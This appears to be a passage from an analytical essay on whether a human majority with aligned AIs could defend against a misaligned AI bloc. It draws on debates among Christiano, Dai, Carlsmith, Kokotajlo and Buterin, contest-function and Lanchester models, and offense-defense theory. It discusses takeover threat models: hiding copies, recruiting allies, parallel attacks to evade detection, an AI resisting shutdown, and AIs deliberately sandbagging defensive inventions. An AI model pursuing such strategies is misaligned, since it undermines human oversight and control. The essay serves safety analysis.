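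The gap in saving could be larger. People want to eat, travel and look after their children, and they spend most of what they have on the present. An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. If it invests all of its 1% and people invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of total investment is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. The table shows what happens if people invest more or less.

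| Part of their resources that people invest | AI's share of investment, starting from 99 to 1 | Starting from 69 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 31% |
| Half | 2% | 47% |
| A tenth | 9% | 82% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 98% |

A majority with 99% of the resources can safely spend quite a lot of them on the present, but a majority with 69% can't safely spend even half.

Christiano expects the AI to gain its advantage only once. He thinks of the 9.9 that people invest as belonging to the part of them that cares about the long term. If people leave that money invested, it grows as fast as the AI's money, and the AI's share stays at about 9%. This requires people to keep themselves from spending the fund later. If both sides earn 10% a year and people reinvest only a tenth of their earnings, their wealth grows by 1% a year while the AI's grows by 10%, and an AI starting with 1% of the wealth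 catches up in about 54 years. Dai raised a similar objection, that people's values may not be consistent over time.

Christiano suggests that the majority can respond by taxing savers, since it presumably makes the laws. Some of its current spending is also investment, because police, hospitals and power grids serve people now and would help defend them later. He therefore does not expect the complications to matter much, though he isn't confident.

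The remaining item on his list is that many civilisations like ours might exist inside computer simulations, and what happens in them could be an important part of people's influence. He sees no obvious way for this to favour either side and doesn't think about it much.

### Whose judgement the AI should follow

Dai thought that many of these failures happen because a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, also defers to their mistakes about their own interests. People may not see why a strategic location matters, or why they should start now on a technology that takes decades to develop. An AI that respects such mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goal without them, especially when misaligned AIs are looking for human errors to exploit. But if an aligned AI overrides its user whenever she is wrong, it is no longer clear that she controls it.

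Christiano replied that the user would leave the planning to the AI, giving it an instruction closer to "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was unintentionally relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete.

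According to Christiano, the narrow examples described one stage of training. Developers would train the deployed AI to imitate an even smarter system, so it would know as much as any misaligned AI about which resources are useful. It would follow the user's preferences on reflection, roughly what she would want after thinking the matter through. He argued that the instruction to keep her in control makes no sense otherwise, because in a complicated world she often can't tell whether she is in control, so the AI has to be guided by what she would say if she understood the situation.

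Issa Rice, another participant, tried to clear up the confusion by listing six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long", including how far ahead it looks, how much the person has reflected, and whether she can follow the AI's reasons herself or only check them with the help of other AIs. Rice was still puzzled that Christiano did not expect the actual user to be unhappy with how far the AI defers to her if she would be happy with it on reflection, since reflection is supposed to change people's minds. Christiano answered that he meant her "actual preferences", and that an ideal process of reflection is the best way anyone can hope to find to capture them. He admitted that any particular process could fail, for example because her reflective self might be selfish and opposed to what she values now.

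Dai then asked about shutting the AI down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's original idea of corrigibility was that an AI should tolerate its creators' attempts to do this. If an AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it might resist when she tries to shut it down. Christiano replied that, for robustness, people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they would not choose it on reflection. This would make the AI safer, but it would also bring back the disadvantage Dai had started with, because the AI would have to obey mistaken commands.

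Dai and Christiano did not settle how an AI would learn what its user would want on reflection. Dai pointed out that the AI has to know how she would want to reflect and has to start with an accurate picture of the right person. If it gets either wrong, it could confidently disobey her, believing this was for her own good. He did not know of anyone who had defended the assumption that AIs would learn these things easily. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said he expected people to fail mainly at this.

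As a compromise, the AI could choose investments by its own judgement but always obey the off switch. This would disadvantage the aligned side less than having the AI ask for approval at every step. How much less would depend on how often people switched the AI off by mistake or because an enemy had persuaded them to.

### When good values are the handicap

Even if developers solved all of these technical problems, so that AIs could serve any set of values equally well, good values might still lose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued this in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He distinguished work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding, but the guard works for what they care about. Similarly, people's values could still direct the work even if human workers could no longer compete and AIs did all of it.

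Carlsmith divides the alignment tax into two parts. The first is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a given set of values, which technical research might eventually remove. The second comes from the values themselves. An AI that refuses to lie or steal because its users think it's wrong has fewer options than an AI willing to do either, and better training methods won't change that.

He also distinguishes contests that favour bad values from races that hurt everyone. In an arms race, two countries build weapons that neither would need if the other had none. Both would rather spend the money on other things, so a treaty they could trust would help them both. He is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. In a contest that favours bad values, one side is happy with the way things are going, so no agreement would be better for both.

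His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips would save most of the matter in each new galaxy to make them, but a locust might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. That could matter over cosmic distances, because a fleet that travels 1% faster makes up a million-year head start in about 100 million years. People could match the locust's speed only by burning the resources they had come for. They couldn't bargain with it to stop either, because it wants to burn resources for its own sake.

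Carlsmith also worries about less exotic handicaps. The most competitive plan might involve suffering or tyranny that decent people would refuse to cause. Some agents might move faster because they don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake, or because they don't care what values their successors have. He cautions against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because that record covers only about a century and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

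The people an AI serves can also hold it back without intending to. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* gives the example of friendly AIs that answer to companies, police forces or governments. Settling space might be outside those organisations' mandates, or their leaders might oppose it, so the AIs would stay on Earth even if a hostile AI left.

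Carlsmith says the usual remedy is to prevent agents like locusts from coming into existence, or to stop them before they become strong. Somebody must watch for them and have the power to act, possibly by limiting reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The same power could produce a tyranny or a society that never learns anything new, but he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such control. This is a problem for the hope that a balance among many AIs will keep people safe, because those AIs would have to agree on strict rules and enforce them together.

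One audience member thought the strategy-stealing assumption was obviously crazy, since some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Another asked whether its failures would systematically favour bad values or could go either way. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible values for one that would beat good ones. The real world may never produce a pure locust, and a rival with bad values may have scruples and weaknesses of its own. But he thinks competition could gradually push agents in that direction by rewarding those that come to value power for its own sake. He also expects locusts to be intelligent and possibly conscious, so a universe full of them might not be worthless, but he considers a terrible outcome plausible enough to take seriously.

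A commenter under Carlsmith's transcript doubted that locusts would take very much. He thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with little effort. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues on physical grounds that conquest between galaxies would probably use more resources than it gained. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy takes 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time anything that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards its target, but if the defenders see the launch, they have about 250,000 years to prepare, and they only need to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet has to slow down before it arrives, and its exhaust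 reveals it to the defenders.

This may protect whoever already holds a galaxy, but it makes getting there first more important, and locusts are good at getting there first. The commenter himself worried about a race to launch space probes, in which people who wanted time to think would fall behind. Christiano had argued that we would lose very little by settling space a few decades later, but this is true only if nobody else gets there in the meantime.

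Strong defences also don't help against an enemy that destroys what it cannot take. The commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could cause it. If so, a tiny group could ruin everything, and the only defence would be to police everywhere someone might try.

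The advantages in Millidge's analysis also depend on the defenders being spread among a huge number of moving habitats. But the conflict in the 99-to-1 scenario would begin with nearly everyone on one planet, where missiles can reach their targets within minutes and signals can reach any computer network in a fraction of a second.

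## When the larger side wins a fight

A majority that can neither deter a misaligned bloc nor reach a deal with it may have to fight. Economists estimate the odds in a conflict with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. In the most common version, the ratio form, a larger side that commits resources A against a smaller side's B wins with probability

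p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ).

The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter. When m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, so a side with 90% of the resources wins 90% of the time. An m of 0.5 describes a fight in which luck or one commander's mistake can cancel out a large advantage. An m of 2 describes a fight in which an advantage builds on itself, as when a bigger army surrounds a smaller one.

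| Split of resources | Larger side's chance, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 69–31 | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 90–10 | 75% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 99–1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

A bloc with 1% of the resources thus has about a 9% chance of winning the noisy fight and a 0.01% chance of winning the decisive one. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain in *Technologies of Conflict* that the outcome becomes a pure lottery as m approaches zero, and that the stronger side always wins as m approaches infinity.

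Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from real battles. It was about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. With a 90–10 split, the larger side would have an 82% chance of winning at the first value and a 99.95% chance at the second. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because the older data are numbers of soldiers while the newer data are only ratios of "combat power". Nobody has similar data for fights between AIs.

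The larger side is usually more likely to win a long war than a single battle. In a war of repeated battles, like the one Park and Tegmark modelled, a side with odds of r to 1 in each battle has odds of rᵏ to 1 of getting k victories ahead before its opponent does, which is equivalent to multiplying m by k. With a 90–10 split and an m of 0.5, the larger side's odds are 3 to 1 in one battle but 27 to 1 in a war that requires a lead of three victories, so its chance of winning rises from 75% to 96%. A weak bloc should therefore prefer a single battle to a long war, and it does best where one successful attack is enough to win.

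In the other main version, the difference form, the result depends on how many more units one side has:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B))),

where k now measures how much each extra unit matters. If k is 0.04, a side with 90 units facing 10 has a 96% chance, and so does a side with 1,090 facing 1,010. The ratio form with m = 1 would give the second side only 52%. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought the ratio form suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He preferred the difference form where losers can hide and winners get tired or distracted. It leaves even a side that commits nothing with some share, since finding and taking everything costs the victor effort. This may suit a misaligned AI that has hidden copies of itself on other people's machines, because the majority could win the war and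 still not find them all.

### Numbers against quality

Contest functions leave out what happens during the fighting. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, modelled this in 1916 with two pairs of equations. In them, the larger side has x units of quality a and the smaller side has y units of quality b, where quality is how fast one unit destroys enemy units.

Lanchester's square law applies when every unit can attack any enemy, so that a side's losses depend only on how many opponents are firing at it:

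dx/dt = −b·y,  dy/dt = −a·x.

His linear law applies when units cannot concentrate their fire, for instance because they can't see their targets. A side then also loses more when it has more units to hit:

dx/dt = −b·x·y,  dy/dt = −a·x·y.

Under the square law, a·x² and b·y² fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes and whichever side starts with the larger value wins. Under the linear law, the same is true of a·x and b·y. If 60 units face 40, the smaller side needs units 60/40 = 1.5 times as good to match the larger side under the linear law, and 60²/40² = 2.25 times as good under the square law. If all units are equally good, the larger side wins with 20 units left under the linear law and about 45 under the square law.

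| Split of units | Quality the smaller side needs, linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 69–31 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 90–10 | 9 times | 81 times |
| 99–1 | 99 times | 9,801 times |

A misaligned bloc with few but very capable AIs would therefore much prefer the linear law. If the bloc switches to a better model that needs four times as much hardware per copy, it can run only a quarter as many copies. To make up for this, each copy must be four times as effective under the linear law and 16 times as effective under the square law. The bloc can also improve its position by hiding, because guerrillas who can see an army that cannot see them inflict losses according to the square law and suffer them according to the linear law.

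Both laws assume that enough weak units can always replace a strong one, which is doubtful for intellectual work. Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. A thousand copies of a model may find no more security holes than one copy would if they all search in the same way. If the smaller bloc's AIs can make plans that the majority's AIs cannot understand, counting copies will overstate the majority's strength. But when the two sides' models are only months apart, as the best open and closed models are now, having more AIs should still be a large advantage.

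Under the square law, the larger side can also lose if it fights in separate groups. Sixty units beat 40 if they fight together, but if they arrive in three groups of 20, the 40 defeat each group in turn and have 20 left. Now suppose one bloc has ten units and faces 90 owners with one unit each. If the owners fight together, they win and their losses are less than one unit. If they fight one at a time, the bloc beats all 90 and has about three units left, because 10² is more than 90 × 1². Under the linear law, dividing the larger side makes no difference.

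Lanchester's equations also ignore luck. The stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treated them as the case in which m is infinite. Hwang thinks this could be misleading, because the equations are averages of a random process and predict well only when the armies are large and not too evenly matched. Hwang also cites studies that confirmed Lanchester's theory with records from the battle of Iwo Jima, but an island battle between two armies is close to the conditions Lanchester had in mind.

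### The record of unequal wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far more powerful. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, since great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included only wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell over time:

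| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

His measure exaggerates the gaps. A country with about 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers counts as ten times as powerful. If that gap was typical of the sample, a win rate of 71.5% corresponds to an m of about 0.4 on his measure of power and 0.8 on a simple count of soldiers. Both values are much closer to the noisy fight in the first table than to the decisive one.

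Arreguin-Toft attributes the upsets mainly to strategy. In some wars both sides take the same approach, as when an invading army meets a defending army in open battle. In others their approaches differ, as when an invading army meets guerrillas who avoid battle. According to a French Ministry of Defence reading note (2013) that reproduces his results, the weaker side won 23.2% of 151 wars in which the approaches matched and 63.6% of 22 wars in which they differed. The second figure represents 14 victories, so classifying a few wars differently would change it noticeably. The results also depend on when a scholar declares a winner. The overview of Arreguin-Toft's book gives the American campaign in Afghanistan in 2002 as an example of a quick victory by the stronger side, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

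The sample contains only wars, so it also leaves out conflicts in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. It therefore understates how often the stronger side gets its way. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it less does best to commit nothing and accept about 7% of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) uses the same kind of model and finds that a conflict can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war.

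Many of the strong sides that lost could also go home. Weak opponents fighting for survival will accept heavy losses, whereas a great power may withdraw once a distant war becomes too long and expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union both survived their defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A majority fighting a misaligned AI for control of the future would have nowhere to withdraw to, so it should be much harder to wear down. But the majority might give up, as great powers have done, if the AI's backers convinced people that the AI wanted only a small, harmless share.

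Population and number of soldiers may also be the wrong measures of strength. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that GDP, military spending and similar measures exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries such as China and India, because much of what those countries produce goes to feeding, policing and protecting their own people. He subtracts these costs and reports that the net figure predicts the outcomes of wars better than gross totals do.

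Beckley's earlier study of hundreds of battles, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, tested whether democracy, Western culture or good relations between soldiers and politicians make armies fight better. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), these factors did not explain military success among countries with similar GDP per person, and democracy even appeared to be a disadvantage. Rich countries have better equipment and better educated officers, and democracies had looked strong because they tend to be rich. Beckley regards Vietnam, the obvious counterexample, as an exception.

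The 99-to-1 scenario is less one-sided when measured in net resources, because people consume much of what they have, which is also why they save less than an AI would. If people can spare only a tenth of their resources for the conflict, the majority has about ten times the bloc's usable resources. With an m of 2 it would still win 99% of the time, but with an m of 0.5 its chance of winning would fall from 91% to 76%. People could cut back in an emergency, as countries do in wartime, so this disadvantage would be greatest at the start of a conflict.

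Good decisions can matter more than numbers. Jia and Skaperdas report a study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt of what helped attackers win battles from 1600 onwards. Each increase of one in the ratio of attackers to defenders, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, added about five percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. Better technology had no clear effect, but better leadership added about 45 points, better intelligence 26 and surprise 14. A more capable AI could help a small bloc in these three areas. However, the historians who rated the commanders knew who had won, so they may have given the winners too much credit for leadership.

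### Small forces that conquered large societies

In 2020 Kokotajlo challenged the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His evidence was three conquests in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and overthrew the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Portuguese, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, to control the region's trade.

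He did not think technology was enough to explain the conquests. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, but they had limited gunpowder and their opponents could kill them. The Portuguese faced enemies with weapons much like their own. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country better. He thought they would have lacked the conquerors' experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast. The conquerors knew how to find allies and which promises they could break, and their opponents had never met anyone like them.

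Some readers replied that disease explained most of the Europeans' success. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity, and one critic argued that a society that has lost 90% of its population no longer functions as one. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and he thought that even in the Americas it could have reduced the defenders' strength by at most about 90%. If a small force could conquer a society 10,000 times its size, correcting for disease would still leave one 1,000 times its size. The two estimates differ because the critic was counting the collapse of government and command as well as the deaths. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*,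 he said that the reading had not changed his overall opinion.

Others thought Kokotajlo had underrated technology. European armies had taken centuries to learn how infantry can stop a cavalry charge. The Incas did not have that time, although their later forces won some open battles once they knew horses better. Reliable monsoon winds made trade routes in the Indian Ocean predictable, which helped a small fleet of strong ships control them. Kokotajlo's choice of cases is also open to question. He thought it unlikely that three such conquerors would come from one small region in one generation by luck, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida in 1528, and only four of his men eventually reached Mexico.

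Local allies are a greater problem for the claim that a few hundred people defeated millions in these conquests. By one estimate in the discussion, indigenous allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army, and many of them had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. A large coalition won that war, and a tiny minority within it ended up in charge. Another reader gave the example of Robert Clive, whose employer, the East India Company, had told him to stay out of politics in Bengal. He persuaded the ruler's commander to change sides, won the battle of Plassey in 1757 and gained a base from which the company came to dominate the region.

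Kokotajlo regarded the alliances as support for his argument. He suggested imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers who gradually become the real rulers of the winning group. They could then use the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. This scenario fits a conflict between mixed blocs well. A misaligned AI with 1% of the resources would not have to defeat the other 99% if it could recruit some of their owners. If it gained 30 percentage points of the resources this way, its chance of winning under the contest function would rise from 1% to 31% when m is 1.

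An AI might use captured resources faster than Cortés could. He had to keep thousands of allies fed and willing to fight. An AI that seizes a data centre can load its own model onto the machines and have obedient workers within hours. Factories and power stations are harder to use. The Spanish could live on the labour and food of the people they conquered, but an AI without capable robots would still need people to repair its power lines and build new chips. In a later debate about AI takeover, one participant thought that an AI could manage without people for 30 years by running on existing chips and repairing other equipment with salvaged parts. A sceptic replied that it would still need at least many thousands of humanlike robots to keep running. An AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason to rule through human allies first.

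Immunity to smallpox has no direct equivalent in a fight between computer systems, though an engineered disease that harms people but not machines would have a similar effect. The conquerors were also the only side with experience, an advantage that is unlikely to recur in the same form. Nobody has fought a war between AI blocs, and an AI trained on human history knows something about past conquests but has no practice. People also know much more about AI than the Aztecs knew about Spain.

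The closest precedent for a majority with aligned AIs may be Japan, which Kokotajlo raised as a contrast. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, but it modernised its army and economy and kept its independence. Kokotajlo thought Japan succeeded because it was not at the same disadvantage in strategy and diplomacy. If the majority's AIs are nearly as capable as the misaligned one, they can tell people which offers to refuse and which allies are about to defect, whereas the Aztecs had no advisers who understood the Spanish that well.

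## Attack and defence in cyberspace and biology

A coalition too weak to win a long war could still win if one successful attack did enough damage. It can also choose its target, while the stronger coalition has to protect everything it depends on. Of the possible attacks, hacking and engineered disease worry researchers most, because a small group can prepare either in secret and without an army.

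### One success in many attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attacks, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 attacks, the defenders would have to stop all but about one attack in 10,000.

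This assumes that the attacker can fail 99 times and carry on. Suppose instead that each failure exposes it with probability d, and that the defenders then shut it down for good. If it keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, its chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 1% and a limit of 100 attempts, detection changes the odds as follows:

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Chance of at least one success |
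|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Defenders who never catch the attacker can do almost as well by learning from its failures. If they halve its chance of success after every attempt, its total chance never exceeds about 2%, however often it tries. But an AI can run many copies of itself, so it could launch all 100 attacks at once. The defenders would then have no time to learn between attacks, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 63% again.

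The attempts may also not be independent. If 100 targets all use the same defence, an attack might work on all of them or none. The attacker then has only a 1% chance of breaking into any target, but a success gives it all 100. If the defences differ, it will probably break into at least one target but almost certainly not all. Varied defences are therefore safer for the majority, unless losing a single target is enough to lose everything.

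Having to defend many targets also weakens the majority's advantage in resources. If the majority must divide 99 units of defence equally among 100 targets, each target gets 0.99, and an opposing bloc that aims its one unit at a single target is slightly stronger there. Defending software is easier than this example suggests, because a single patch can protect every machine that installs it.

### When more investment helps the defender

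AI will probably let both sides search for software flaws far more thoroughly than people can. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined who gains when both sides invest more in a conflict. Earlier scholars had often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that this ratio can change as both sides spend more.

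One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. In a system with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect nine zero-days if each side finds ten flaws, and 25 if each finds 50. The number then falls to nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when the defender has found them all.

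A bloc that the majority outspends 99 to 1 does much worse, but not as badly as the ratio might suggest. In a system with 10,000 flaws, the model gives these results:

| Bloc's effort | Majority's effort | Flaws only the bloc knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 9 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 25 |
| 90 | 8,910 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 |

The majority's advantage is decisive only once it has found nearly every flaw, because until then the opposing bloc needs to find only a few that the majority has missed.

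Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops per side. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. If each army has two units, a defender covering all ten points has only a fifth of a unit at each, so the attacker can send one unit to each of two points and break through both. If each army has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't break through anywhere.

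They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is almost impossible to attack successfully.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and a success at one point is enough to do real damage.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through, whether that is one out of four or 100 out of 400, so the damage keeps growing as both sides buy more. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might come closer to a wall, since they can hover and stop several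 attackers in turn.

An article in War on the Rocks says the attack-then-defence pattern can help predict shifts in a wide range of domains. This gives some support to the warning in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that advanced AI could help terrorists and rogue states do harm without helping anyone prevent it. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, that could well be true for a time, but it would stop being true if defenders ever found flaws faster than programmers created them.

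The flaw model leaves out new flaws. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws a month and defenders find half of all existing flaws each month. The number left over settles at about 100. Finding 90% each month would lower that to about 11, but not to zero. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

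### Defences that don't depend on good AIs

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin sets out a political programme named for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants society to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. He wants them to keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter removes a virus whoever released it, so its protection doesn't depend on which bloc has the most resources.

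Buterin thinks leaving out any part of the programme would be dangerous. If everybody gets powerful technology and nobody favours defence, people face constant danger until someone offers to protect them and stays in power permanently. If a central authority runs the defence, it can cause the disaster itself. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. And if society tries to avoid danger by giving up progress, those who cheat will get ahead.

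The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who said there might not be time to build defences. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world must also slow the dangerous work down. Buterin's first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and then uses to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would give the world a way to cut its computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week.

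Using the switch could backfire in the 99-to-1 scenario. If the misaligned bloc had chips without the lock, a 90% cut would shrink the majority's computing power from 99 times the bloc's to about ten times. The switch would work best before a conflict, while the misaligned AI still relied on other people's hardware.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thought a world capable of that would also have better protection against disease. He also thought that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings.

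Buterin was just as hopeful about computer security. He thought AI tools could find nearly all the bugs in a program before its maker releases it, and engineers could isolate the most important parts of a system so that a flaw elsewhere does little harm. He expected bugs to remain in less important software, because companies would use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He acknowledged that most experts are less optimistic. His evidence that bugs are becoming rarer is thin, since it comes from a survey he had an AI research tool produce.

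Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, or AIs that the leading AI doesn't control, must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack all of their systems at once. And it must not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To meet the third condition, Buterin relies on loyal personal AIs, much as LeCun does, and wants them to run on people's own devices.

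### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments. He agreed with Buterin that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to "hunt down all the wolves", but said that people don't always have the choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they can't give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He thought superintelligence was a similar case, in which the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy even if weaker ones are not.

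Abram Demski, another AI researcher, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the defensive inventions would have to come from AIs, and the best AIs are all on the same side. If an invention would block their takeover, they could deliberately fail to produce it or make a poor version. Tom Davidson replied that this might expose them. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI.

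Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such a suspicion. He said that OpenAI has not adopted every safeguard that outsiders might propose against its own concentration of power, but people disagree about which safeguards matter, so the public doesn't treat this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise sponsor many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Finnveden answered that a company's staff have much more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted it.

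Demski's objection is weaker in the 99-to-1 scenario, where the majority has AIs that really want to help, but it becomes serious again if those AIs share a fault. Buterin's programme therefore depends on loyal AIs more than its slogan suggests. People can use an air filter without trusting any AI, but they would have to trust whichever AI designed an unfamiliar vaccine or declared a power grid secure.

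Good defences may also not be enough to win. Kokotajlo said that if France made its power grid and computer networks impossible to hack, it would still have to defeat the robot army that the leading AI had built in the meantime. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick massacre in his scenario.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would build defences in time. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions other AIs have encouraged. He also said that societies often fail to protect themselves against the next disaster even after suffering one.

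Another critique, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, argues that it is a mistake to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones at all, because a technology's effect depends on how states use it. Anti-missile systems, for example, are defensive but can be very destabilising. A country that expects to stop its enemy's missiles may feel freer to attack, and its enemy may want to strike before the system is ready. The critique makes a partial exception for biology, where some defensive technologies look very promising.

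### What a law-abiding defender may do

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) ask whether AIs that follow their users' intentions could protect the world from one trying to take it over. They think the law would seriously handicap the defending AIs. An attacking AI can break into data centres, steal money and pay people to help it, while a defending AI acts for people or organisations that the law can punish. LeCun's "good AI" might therefore not have permission to stop the bad one.

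How much it could do would depend on whom it worked for:

| Defender | What it may do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few rights outside them |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers | Must wait for a crime, and stop at the border |
| Army | Act abroad | Normally can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Secret service | Act covertly at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a wider conflict |
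| AI that runs a state or advises its leader | Do whatever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

The owner of a dangerous AI could make it harder to stop. If the owner agrees that it has gone wrong, defenders can get permission to stop it. But some owners may not believe their AI is dangerous, and others may want it to take over. In both cases the police might have to wait for the AI to break a law, and Barten and Martin point out that a very persuasive AI might gain power without breaking any.

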